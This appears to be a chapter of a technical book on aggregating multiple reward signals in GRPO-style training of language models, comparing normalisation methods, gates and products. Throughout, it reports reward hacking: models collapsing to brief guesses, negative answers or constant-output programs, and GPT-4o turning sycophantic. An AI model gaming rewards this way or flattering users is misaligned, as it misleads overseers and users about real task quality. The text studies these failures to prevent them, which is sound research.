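Standardising can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose four responses are all correct, but a small length penalty makes their rewards 1.000, 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997. Their advantages then run from +1.34 to −1.34, about as large as if some had been right and others wrong. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes this problem for a reward that shrinks slightly with each token of reasoning, and avoids it by not dividing by the standard deviation.

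Lowering the weight on such a signal doesn't help when nothing else varies within the group, because the division cancels the weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) added a small reward at each step of an agent's task and varied its coefficient over a tenfold range. The advantages stayed about the same size, and training collapsed at every setting.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the total reward but replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations, which do not depend on scale. In the paper's example, one large-scale reward supplies 91% of the variance of the total, so it largely determines the original divisor. The change multiplies all the advantages for a prompt by the same positive number, so it alters how much each prompt counts but leaves the exchange rate between rewards unchanged. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass rate on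 four programming tests was 51.5%, compared with 47.3% under GRPO. An improvement after a change in normalisation therefore does not prove that the rewards have become better balanced.

### Standardising each signal: MO-GRPO

MO-GRPO standardises each signal within the group before adding:

$$A=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_k-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}.$$

If the $K$ signals are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage. For the two signals above, both correlations become 0.71, instead of 0.24 and 0.97. Multiplying a reward by 10 no longer changes the advantage.

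Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on an artificial problem in which a small network chose among 50 options. Each option had three rewards based on the same underlying value, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The test favours MO-GRPO because the signal with the largest spread is also the least informative. In other cases, a large spread may reflect real differences in quality, and a nearly constant signal may vary mainly by chance.

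They then trained models to translate from English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to earn a high Japanese readability score by answering in English. GPT-4o-mini judged the GRPO model's translations better than the original model's 35.6% of the time, and the MO-GRPO model's better 68.8% of the time. In translation into Chinese, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

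Most of this difference disappeared when Ichihara and colleagues repaired the grader by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language. GRPO then produced such text 1.2% of the time and MO-GRPO 0.6%, and their win rates over the original model were 71.5% and 74.0%. In the Japanese task, dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, estimated from earlier data, worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. Putting the rewards on a sensible common scale seems to matter more here than recalculating the scale for every prompt.

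MO-GRPO can also keep a model's scores from changing much. In an instruction-following experiment, a reward model that favoured long answers competed with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised a Qwen model's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter and they conflict, but it means that training achieved very little.

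### GDPO and the price of a pass

GDPO, from the chip company Nvidia, also standardises each signal within the group. It then applies the developers' weights, adds the results and standardises the sums across the whole training batch. In the two-response example, a response that passes both graders while the other fails both gets +0.71 from each signal, or +1.41 before the batch-wide step. A response that passes only one more grader than the other gets +0.71, so GDPO distinguishes two cases that GRPO treats the same.

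GDPO does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses. The plain-language summary of *GDPO* gives the example of an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one, which can get identical scores under GRPO. If those are the only two responses, they also get identical scores under GDPO, because each gains 0.71 on one signal and loses 0.71 on the other. Liu and colleagues also claim non-zero advantages for three responses that score $(1,1,0)$ on one signal and $(0,0,1)$ on the other. But these signals become exact opposites when standardised, so with equal weights every sum is zero.

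GDPO can separate responses with equal totals when the signals have different spreads. Suppose a model tries the remainder problem four times. One answer is correct but long, two are brief but wrong, and one is long and wrong. The table uses standard deviations calculated with $n$ in the denominator, as in the earlier GRPO example, and leaves out GDPO's batch-wide step.

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum |
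|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, brief (two responses) | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The correct answer ranks higher under GDPO because correctness has the smaller spread. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect gives each raw reward a weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$ on each prompt, so the rate of exchange between qualities changes from prompt to prompt.

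This can also work against correctness. Suppose a model gives 16 responses, of which 15 are brief and 8 are correct, and the only long response is one of the correct ones. Brevity then has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.5 for correctness, so the penalty for a long response is large. The long correct response gets an advantage of −2.87, while each brief wrong response gets −0.74. GRPO would have given them the same advantage.

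### GDPO in experiments

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on calling software functions, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correctly formatted outputs, while GDPO averaged 32.8% and 80.7%. Since the rewards had different ranges, the improvement may come from a better scale, the distinctions GDPO recovers, or both. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes the two cases in the example above, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

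The mathematics training used one reward for correct answers and another for answers of no more than 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, the length reward rose almost to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. The table gives final accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
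|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models, but each model was still less accurate on AIME after training than before. On some easier tests, accuracy improved as answers became shorter.

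Lowering the weight on length did little to protect correctness. With the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing this weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. Even a low weight is enough to get a quality that the model can easily produce.

Liu and colleagues therefore tried rewarding short answers only when they were also correct. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and $b$ is 1 for a short enough one, the reward changes from $a+b$ to $a+ab$. A short wrong answer then gets no reward, and the two scores become complements in the rule. Under GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its starting level, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from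 2.1% to 29.2%. With the conditional reward, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a developer would expect.

In programming, models were trained with one reward for passing tests and another for responses that were both correct and short enough. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four sets of problems. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had about the same pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses.

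Other researchers have found smaller differences. Hu and colleagues trained programming models of four sizes on seven rewards. Average pass rates under GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 points at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. In the function-calling experiments by Olaleye and colleagues, training reward was almost the same under both methods with two signals. With three signals, GDPO was more accurate on new prompts (0.446 compared with 0.397), although the GRPO runs varied widely. With four, GRPO was slightly ahead in the two runs with recorded results.

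The training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) are less favourable to GDPO, since none of the four variants tried beat a baseline that made secondary rewards depend on correctness. The paper attributes the first variant's result to normalising five signals separately, which diluted the correctness signal. The evidence is limited, because another variant ran out of memory and the logs give few details.

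### Correcting for correlation

GDPO gives signals equal scales but still counts their overlap more than once. Some newer methods remove the correlations before adding, a step that statisticians call whitening. If $\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix of the signals and $\mathbf z$ is the list of a response's standardised scores, the total becomes

$$\mathbf w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf z.$$

In the example with three equally weighted signals, whitening multiplies the two overlapping signals by 0.73 and leaves the third unchanged. The three signals' covariances with the total change from 1.9, 1.9 and 1 to 1.38, 1.38 and 1. Whitening therefore reduces the double counting but does not remove it. Two exact copies would together still count as about 1.4 signals.

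When there are only two signals, and they have equal weights and equal spreads, whitening multiplies both by the same number, so it cannot change the rate of exchange between them. It changes only how large the total is compared with the totals for other tasks.

Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO), from Bai, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan, combines whitening with a different way of standardising. It ranks the responses to a prompt by score, compresses the large gaps between them, and maps their positions onto a normal distribution. This prevents one unusually good or bad response from receiving most of the advantage. RDPO then whitens the signals separately for each kind of task. Three of the four tasks have only two signals, so any effect of whitening on the balance between signals should be greatest in the fourth, general writing.

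A small model scored 78.6 under GDPO and 83.6 under RDPO on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Either change alone gave a score between 81 and 82. But on creative writing prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, the score fell from 30.1 before training to 24.0 under GDPO and 21.5 under RDPO.

The results for Meituan's much larger LongCat-Flash model point the other way. RDPO scored 89.0% on the same creative writing prompts, against 82.5% for GRPO, and 76.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, against 65.8%. Results in mathematics and programming were mixed. Bai and colleagues did not report a GDPO run at this scale, so the comparison does not show what RDPO adds to standardising each signal. They also reduced the secondary rewards whenever the main score fell below 0.5, so their rewards already limited how far style or brevity could make up for a bad answer.

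Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also whiten the signals in *GEOMA*, but then combine them with rules such as a soft minimum, which favours responses without a very low score. They report that mathematics accuracy was 1.5% higher on average than under GDPO, with 1.5 times the token efficiency. Because GEOMA changes both the treatment of correlations and the aggregation rule, this comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from whitening.

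Whitening can even reverse a reward. Olaleye and colleagues prove that with two signals of weights $a>b>0$, the lighter one receives a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, the weight on the standardised format signal turns negative once the correlation between the two signals exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the standardised signals are 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format, so a correct answer without the required format scores higher than a correct answer with it. This happened in a training run on school mathematics, where the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. Under GDPO, both rewards rose.

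Their function-calling experiments also give little reason to expect whitening to improve performance on new prompts. With three rewards, their whitening method achieved 3.8% more training reward than GDPO, but its accuracy on new prompts was 0.438 compared with GDPO's 0.446, a difference that could be due to chance. With four rewards, it achieved 3.9% more training reward, but its accuracy was about 0.03 lower. The method also standardised across the batch instead of within each prompt's group, so some of these differences may not come from whitening.

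### The price is still fixed within a group

Standardising each signal stops a reward from dominating just because its numbers are larger, and it recovers some distinctions that GRPO loses. But within a group, it only replaces one set of fixed weights with another.

Suppose three responses to a prompt have the profiles $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.45,0.45)$. GRPO gives the two extremes +0.71 each and the balanced response −1.41. GDPO's sums before the batch-wide step are +0.08, +0.08 and −0.16, so the balanced response gets a smaller penalty but still ranks last. Whitening with the correlation in this group gives +1, +1 and −2, because the two scores almost always move in opposite directions, so their sum varies little and whitening enlarges that variation. *RVPO* (2026) keeps GDPO's separate standardising but replaces the average with a soft minimum, which can put the balanced response first.

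## How substitution leads to gaming of the weakest measure

However developers scale their signals, a sum still rewards a response that earns the easy score and misses the hard one. The argument that training will settle on such responses has four premises:

1. The signals are substitutes in the aggregation rule, so a gain on one makes up for a loss on another.
2. One signal is cheaper to raise than the others, because the model can raise it without the quality it stands for.
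3. Training reinforces responses that already earn above-average reward, so it strengthens whatever pays soonest.
4. As those responses spread, the model gives fewer of the responses that would teach it the harder quality.

If all four premises hold, the model ends up with a high score on the easier signal and little of the harder quality. This is gaming only if the designers value the harder quality enough, which none of the premises establishes.

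Sometimes the first two premises are enough. If a response that earns only the easy score has the highest combined reward, any algorithm that maximises the combined reward will choose it, and a better algorithm will only find it faster. The last two premises are needed to explain cases where a different policy has a higher combined reward but training never reaches it.

### The weakest measure and the lowest-scoring measure

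In this argument, the weakest measure is the one whose score the model can most easily raise without improving the quality it is meant to measure. It is not necessarily the one on which the model currently scores lowest.

Before training in one experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B answered 4.9% of attempts correctly and kept only 1.1% of them under 200 tokens. Brevity was the lowest-scoring measure, and it was also the weakest, since a bare guess always passes it. After training on the average of the two rewards, the model kept every answer brief and got 20.7% correct. Correctness now scored lowest, but brevity was still the weakest measure. A developer who gave more weight to whichever score was lowest would have started by encouraging bare guesses.

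The example also shows that a reward can be easy to earn even if the model rarely earns it at first. Once the model has found the trick, it can earn the brevity reward every time, whereas an honest attempt at a hard problem often fails.

### A model with two ways to earn reward

Li and colleagues analyse this difference in reliability with a model small enough to work through by hand. The policy chooses among three actions for a single prompt. The auxiliary action, such as giving a bare guess, always earns the auxiliary reward. The primary action, such as working through the problem, can earn the primary reward but may fail to. The third action earns nothing.

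Two numbers describe the prompt. The compatibility $\eta$ is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and it is the same for both actions. The primary success rate $\rho$ is the chance that the primary action earns the primary reward when it does not earn both. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the outcomes have these probabilities:

| Outcome | Auxiliary action | Primary action |
|---|---|---|
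| Correct and brief | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Brief only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |

If the combined reward is the average of the two scores, a response that earns both gets 1 and a response that earns one gets 0.5. The expected rewards are

$$\text{auxiliary: } 0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55,\qquad \text{primary: } 0.1+0.81\times0.5=0.505.$$

The primary action is correct 91% of the time and the auxiliary action only 10% of the time, yet the auxiliary action has the higher reward. The auxiliary action always receives some reward, while the primary action receives none 9% of the time.

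Suppose the designers actually weight correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. The auxiliary action is worth $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$, and the primary action is worth $0.1+0.81\times0.9=0.83$. Maximising the averaged reward therefore selects the auxiliary action, which has less than a quarter of the primary action's true value.

For any rule $f$ that treats the two signals alike, the gap in expected reward is

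$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr].$$

The gap is positive whenever one success earns more than zero successes and neither $\eta$ nor $\rho$ equals 1. Even a primary action that succeeds 99% of the time does very slightly worse than an auxiliary action that never fails.

### What Theorem 1 proves

A higher expected reward does not guarantee that GRPO will find the auxiliary action, because GRPO compares responses within small groups and starts from whatever the model already does. Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues covers this step. It assumes that:

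- the rule is symmetric, so the reward does not depend on which of the two signals a response earned;
- one success earns more than none, and two successes earn at least as much as one;
- $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1;
- each group has at least two responses, and every action starts with some probability.

By the theorem, the probability of the auxiliary action then tends to 1, even if the primary action starts out much more likely. The proof removes sampling randomness by replacing each GRPO update with its average over all the groups the policy could produce. It also leaves out the drift penalty and clipping, which limits the size of updates.

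The proof compares the two actions under the same two random draws. One draw decides whether a response earns both rewards, and the other decides whether an attempt at correctness succeeds. For any pair of draws, the auxiliary action earns at least as much as the primary action, and it earns more when both draws fail. A response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage at every stage of training.

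The auxiliary action can still fall further behind the primary action at first, because GRPO changes common actions faster than rare ones. Li and colleagues calculate a run that starts with 50% probability on the useless action, 5% on the auxiliary action and 45% on the primary action. At first the primary action gains most, and the true value rises from 0.38. Once the useless action has nearly gone, the auxiliary action grows at the primary action's expense, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates, and the true value falls towards 0.19.

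The takeover can also be very slow. With $\rho=0.5$, $\eta=0.8$ and an unfavourable start, it takes about a million updates, far more than a typical training run. Developers therefore cannot predict the outcome of a 500-step run from a theorem about the limit.

A stronger assumption is that both actions are equally likely to earn both rewards. Suppose the model could also learn to reason briefly, with a 90% chance of being both correct and brief and a 10% chance of earning nothing. This action would be worth 0.9 under both the averaged reward and the true objective, making it the best choice under each. The theorem applies to a model with no such action, so it assumes that correctness and brevity are hard for the model to achieve together, as well as substitutes in the reward rule.

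The same assumption lets Theorem 1 apply even when the scores are complements. Consider a rule that gives a reward of 0.1 for either success alone and 1 for both. The scores are complements by the cross-partial test, since correctness adds 0.9 to the reward of a brief response and only 0.1 to that of a long one. The theorem still applies because the large reward for achieving both is equally likely under either action and cancels out. Even a small reward for one success alone can therefore decide the outcome when a model cannot get better at achieving both.

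### Training runs with summed and normalised rewards

Li and colleagues then trained two Qwen models for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems. One auxiliary reward was for answers under 200 tokens, and the other was for negative final answers, although the correct answer is negative on only about 5% of the problems. The table gives pass@4 on 1,498 new problems, the share that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

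| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Average of both | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Average, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |

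With the averaged reward and the brevity signal, Qwen3-4B ended up giving answers that averaged nine tokens, just long enough for a template and a guess. Its pass@4 was 0.220, about a third of the 0.634 it reached when trained on correctness alone. With the negative-answer signal, nearly every answer was negative and pass@4 fell to 0.041.

The brevity result is still higher than the untrained model's score of 0.076, but that starting score is probably misleading. Responses were capped at 512 tokens and the untrained model averaged 497, so the cap must have cut off many solutions before they reached an answer. This also made correct answers unusually rare at the start, which gave the shortcut an advantage.

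MO-GRPO, which standardises each signal before adding, did no better than the plain average. Theorem 1 doesn't cover it, and in the two-action model its behaviour depends on the compatibility $\eta$. From the same starting point, it moves to the auxiliary action even faster than GRPO when $\eta=0.1$, but stays with the primary action when $\eta=0.2$. If a policy takes mostly the primary action and $\eta$ is low, brief responses are rare, so standardising gives each one a very large advantage. A higher $\eta$ makes brief responses more common and shrinks that advantage.

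Adding a drift penalty didn't fix the averaged reward either. With a small penalty, Qwen3-4B answered 20.3% of attempts correctly under the brevity signal, about the same as with no penalty. With a penalty 100 times as large, the model hardly learned anything, and its accuracy stayed near the initial 5%.

The same failure occurred in programming, with one reward for passing all tests and another for finishing within 60 milliseconds. When the two rewards were averaged, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@4 fell from 0.176 before training to 0.096, while training on the test reward alone raised it to 0.325. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, pass@4 fell to zero. In the examples Li and colleagues print, the programs output a constant without reading the input.

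Two models were also trained with equally weighted rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers. Both learned the two easy objectives in turn, first brevity and then negative answers, and finished with fewer than 2% of attempts correct.

These auxiliary signals are synthetic. Rewards for short answers and fast programs resemble ones that developers use, but no developer would deliberately reward negative answers. The negative-answer runs show how a model exploits a signal that is very easy to satisfy, but they are little evidence of how easy real signals are to satisfy.

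The models had between 1.7 and 30 billion parameters, and the damage varied with the signal. On Qwen3-30B, the brevity reward made answers collapse to nine tokens early in training. They then recovered and fluctuated, and the final accuracy was 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to reason within its 128-token limit and kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.766 for correctness alone. On the negative-answer signal, both models collapsed almost completely, though Qwen3-30B first matched the correctness-only run for most of its training.

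### Why a small weight may not help

A developer who sees the brevity reward dominating will naturally reduce its weight. In the two-action model with incompatible rewards ($\eta=0$), this should work if the ratio of the auxiliary reward's weight to the primary reward's weight is below $\rho$, because the primary action then has the higher expected reward.

GRPO can cancel that reduction. As the experiment with step rewards for an agent showed, dividing by the standard deviation removes a signal's weight when nothing else varies within the group. A group with no correct response is exactly this case. Suppose eight responses are all wrong and three of them are brief. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the brief responses get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. The mean is 0.0375 and the standard deviation is 0.048, so each brief response has an advantage of

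$$\frac{0.1-0.0375}{0.048}\approx1.29.$$

The advantage is 1.29 whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001. The low weight matters only in groups that contain a correct response, and those groups are rare on hard prompts. Before training, Qwen3-4B failed all four attempts on 92% of the held-out problems.

Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be relative to the primary weight before the auxiliary action wins. The two GRPO columns use different starting policies, one with 85% probability on the primary action and the other with 60% probability on the auxiliary action.

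| Primary success rate | No division by standard deviation | GRPO, mostly primary start | GRPO, mostly auxiliary start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |

On easy prompts, GRPO tolerates a larger auxiliary weight than the expected rewards imply. On hard prompts it tolerates much less, and from the mostly auxiliary start even a weight one-thousandth of the primary one is too large. Since a training set mixes easy and hard prompts, no single weight is safe for all of them.

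In the experiments, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed in three of the four settings. They worked for Qwen3-4B with the negative-answer signal, where pass@4 was 0.616 and only 4.1% of answers were negative, about the same as when training on correctness alone. The reason is unclear. Only 0.5% of that model's answers were negative at the start, so it may have learned to solve problems before it learned the shortcut. But the smaller model started at 0.7% and still collapsed. Li and colleagues tried several auxiliary weights between 0.1 and 0.5 on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative.

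They used the small weight only with standard GRPO. Their table suggests that this weight would be safer if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, since a ratio of 1 to 9 should then favour the primary action on any prompt where $\rho$ is above about 0.11. They prefer a gate that gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct.

### How correct answers become rare

Yuan and colleagues describe the collapse during training on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. Wrong answers with good format and acceptable length (profile $(0,1,1)$) quickly became the most common.

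They diagnose two problems. In what they call "profile aliasing", different profiles get the same total. In "shortcut lock-in", once the easy profiles dominate, the model gives too few correct responses to learn from.

Aliasing alone cannot explain the collapse, because the sum is 3 for the profile $(1,1,1)$ and only 2 for the shortcut. As in the earlier four-response example, the shortcut can still spread first if most of the model's correct answers are badly formatted and too long at the start of training.

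The reported accuracies suggest that lock-in can set in quickly. Yuan and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt. If all prompts were equally hard, a group would contain no correct response 9% of the time at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47% of the time at 0.090. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so both figures are higher in practice. When a group has no correct response, only format and length determine the update. Within five training steps, the correctness signal could therefore go from being present in most groups to being missing from about half of them or more.

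On three sets of test problems, equal weights lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 55.9% to 37.5%. On the hardest set, AIME, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 6.8%. Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to the other two rewards made the drop smaller, with an average of 45.9%.

The diagnosis does not fit every result. With the same equal weights, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B rose from 8.5% to 15.9%, although it fell to zero on AIME. This model solved few problems before training, so the shortcut could do less damage to its accuracy. When rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence were highly correlated, all three rose together. That result is weaker evidence of real improvement, because the same reward model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores.

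The training algorithm also made a large difference. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B finished at 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under proximal policy optimization, compared with 37.5% under GRPO. Proximal policy optimization and GRPO used the same sum of rewards, so the sum cannot be the whole cause of the collapse. The difference may partly be because the model learned the easy rewards less thoroughly under proximal policy optimization, where only 53% of its test answers had the right format, compared with 94% under GRPO.

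GDPO's strong result seems to conflict with the failure of MO-GRPO, which also standardises each signal. The experiments used different rewards, and the GDPO runs left more room for reasoning, with a limit of 3,000 tokens compared with 512 in the MO-GRPO runs. Standardising may help when a model can still reach correct answers often enough to learn from them, but neither experiment tests this directly. Yuan and colleagues instead propose changing the reward weights during training.

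### Two cases from practice

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic, and began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

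OpenAI's account fits the argument well. Agreeing with users earns their approval and takes less skill than giving them advice they will later be glad of. A new signal can also weaken an old one whose weight stays the same, because training depends on differences in reward between responses, and the new signal adds to those differences. But OpenAI made several changes in the same update, and it did not publish its aggregation rule or a comparison without the new signal, so its diagnosis, though informed, is hard for outsiders to check.

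The second case comes from a practitioner with far fewer resources. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by searching. The reward added two scores, one for correctness, based on the words the model's answer shared with the reference answer, and one for grounding the answer in the retrieved passages. It subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and invalid commands. The model could earn the grounding score and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

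At step 500, the model's answers exactly matched the reference on 26.8% of held-out questions on average. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score was about 0.50 and about 88% of answers counted as grounded. At step 1,302 training broke down more obviously, as responses grew long enough to hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416, so he blamed the structure of the reward.

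This case is less clear than the book suggests. It describes a model that searched a great deal to look diligent, but the log for step 1,000 records only about one query per question, which fits the penalty on searches better. The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain. Many of the project's early evaluations used about 36 questions from each dataset, for which Verma puts the margin of error at 16 percentage points, and some later results for the same model conflict.

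A model trained on the correctness score alone also collapsed, at around step 600, after making many useless searches. Removing the other signals therefore did not prevent collapse, and instability in the training method may have contributed to both failures. The correctness score is also a proxy, since an answer can share words with the reference and still be wrong. The case is stronger evidence that a combined score can hide a fall in accuracy than that adding the scores caused the fall.

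### Did the model only do what the weights said?

If a model trained with equal weights gives brief wrong answers, a critic could say that it did what the developers asked, and that calling this hacking shifts blame away from their poor choice of reward.

The critic is right about what happened in the runs with equal weights. The final Qwen3-4B model in the brevity experiment, which gave nine-token guesses, had an average combined reward of 0.60. By the same measure, the model trained on correctness alone would have scored 0.35, and the one trained with the gate would have scored 0.57.

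Whether this counts as hacking depends on the true objective. Li and colleagues call it multi-reward hacking when, for every policy that maximises the combined reward, some other policy has a lower combined reward but a higher true value. In the two-action model with $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the answer changes with what the designers want:

| True objective | Auxiliary action | Primary action | Is choosing the auxiliary action hacking? |
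|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.19 | 0.83 | Yes |
| 0.52 correctness, 0.48 brevity | 0.53 | 0.52 | No |
| Equal weights | 0.55 | 0.505 | No |

If the true objective is a weighted sum, guessing counts as hacking when $\rho$ times the true weight on correctness exceeds the true weight on brevity. Designers who care only slightly more about correctness than about brevity would be content with the guesses, because an attempt at a correct answer sometimes fails.

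Whether a run counts as hacking also depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* counts a policy as hacking only if it does worse than a base policy. If the true objective is pass@4 and the base policy is the untrained model, the brevity run on Qwen3-4B does not qualify, because it rose from 0.076 to 0.220, but the negative-answer run does, because it ended at 0.041. Few developers would be satisfied with the brevity run's result when training on correctness alone reached 0.634, so comparing a run with the best available alternative seems more useful here than comparing it with the starting point.

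The critic's account fails for the runs with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that followed those weights would have kept solving problems. The table compares the final models' weighted scores, using 0.9 and 0.1 for all of them.

| Setting | Trained on the weighted sum | Trained on correctness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, brief | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, brief | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative | 0.12 | 0.28 |

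In all three failed runs, a model that never received the auxiliary reward scored higher on the weighted sum than the model trained to maximise that sum. Even weights that exactly matched the developers' priorities would have led to the shortcut, because GRPO did not apply those weights in groups without a correct answer.

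## Products, minimums, gates and constraints: rules that tie the scores together

Developers can limit substitution by making the reward for raising one score depend on another score. A product multiplies the scores, and a minimum counts only the lowest. A gate withholds credit for the other scores unless a response passes a test. With a constraint, developers set a limit for one average score, and training adjusts that score's weight until the model meets the limit.

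Suppose two graders score four answers to the question about household cleaning products. The gate in the last column sets the reward to the helpfulness score if the safety score is at least 0.7, and to zero otherwise.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Instructions for a toxic gas | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
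| Detailed, with a borderline passage | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| General advice | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average gives the flat refusal more than half of the maximum reward, while the other rules give it a tenth. The average, the product and the minimum all rank the borderline answer above the general advice, but the gate ranks the general advice higher.

### Safe-completion training

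Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI used a product of two scores in training GPT-5. One grader gives each response a safety score $s$, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. On safety-related prompts, the reward is

$$r = h\cdot s.$$

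OpenAI had trained earlier models to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of a request, which made them sensitive to wording. The o3 model fully answered a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when it sounded like an engineering problem, but refused a differently worded request for the same details. The new reward depends on what the response contains. Its helpfulness score also covers indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative, so a model can still earn reward when a full answer would violate the policy.

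To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to either comply or refuse and the other with safe-completions. They graded both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer but changed safety little on clearly harmless or clearly malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious requests, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale somewhat favours the new method, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a response that adds safety education scores 2.

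Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also preferred the new version. On prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In tests on biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the models differ in many other ways.

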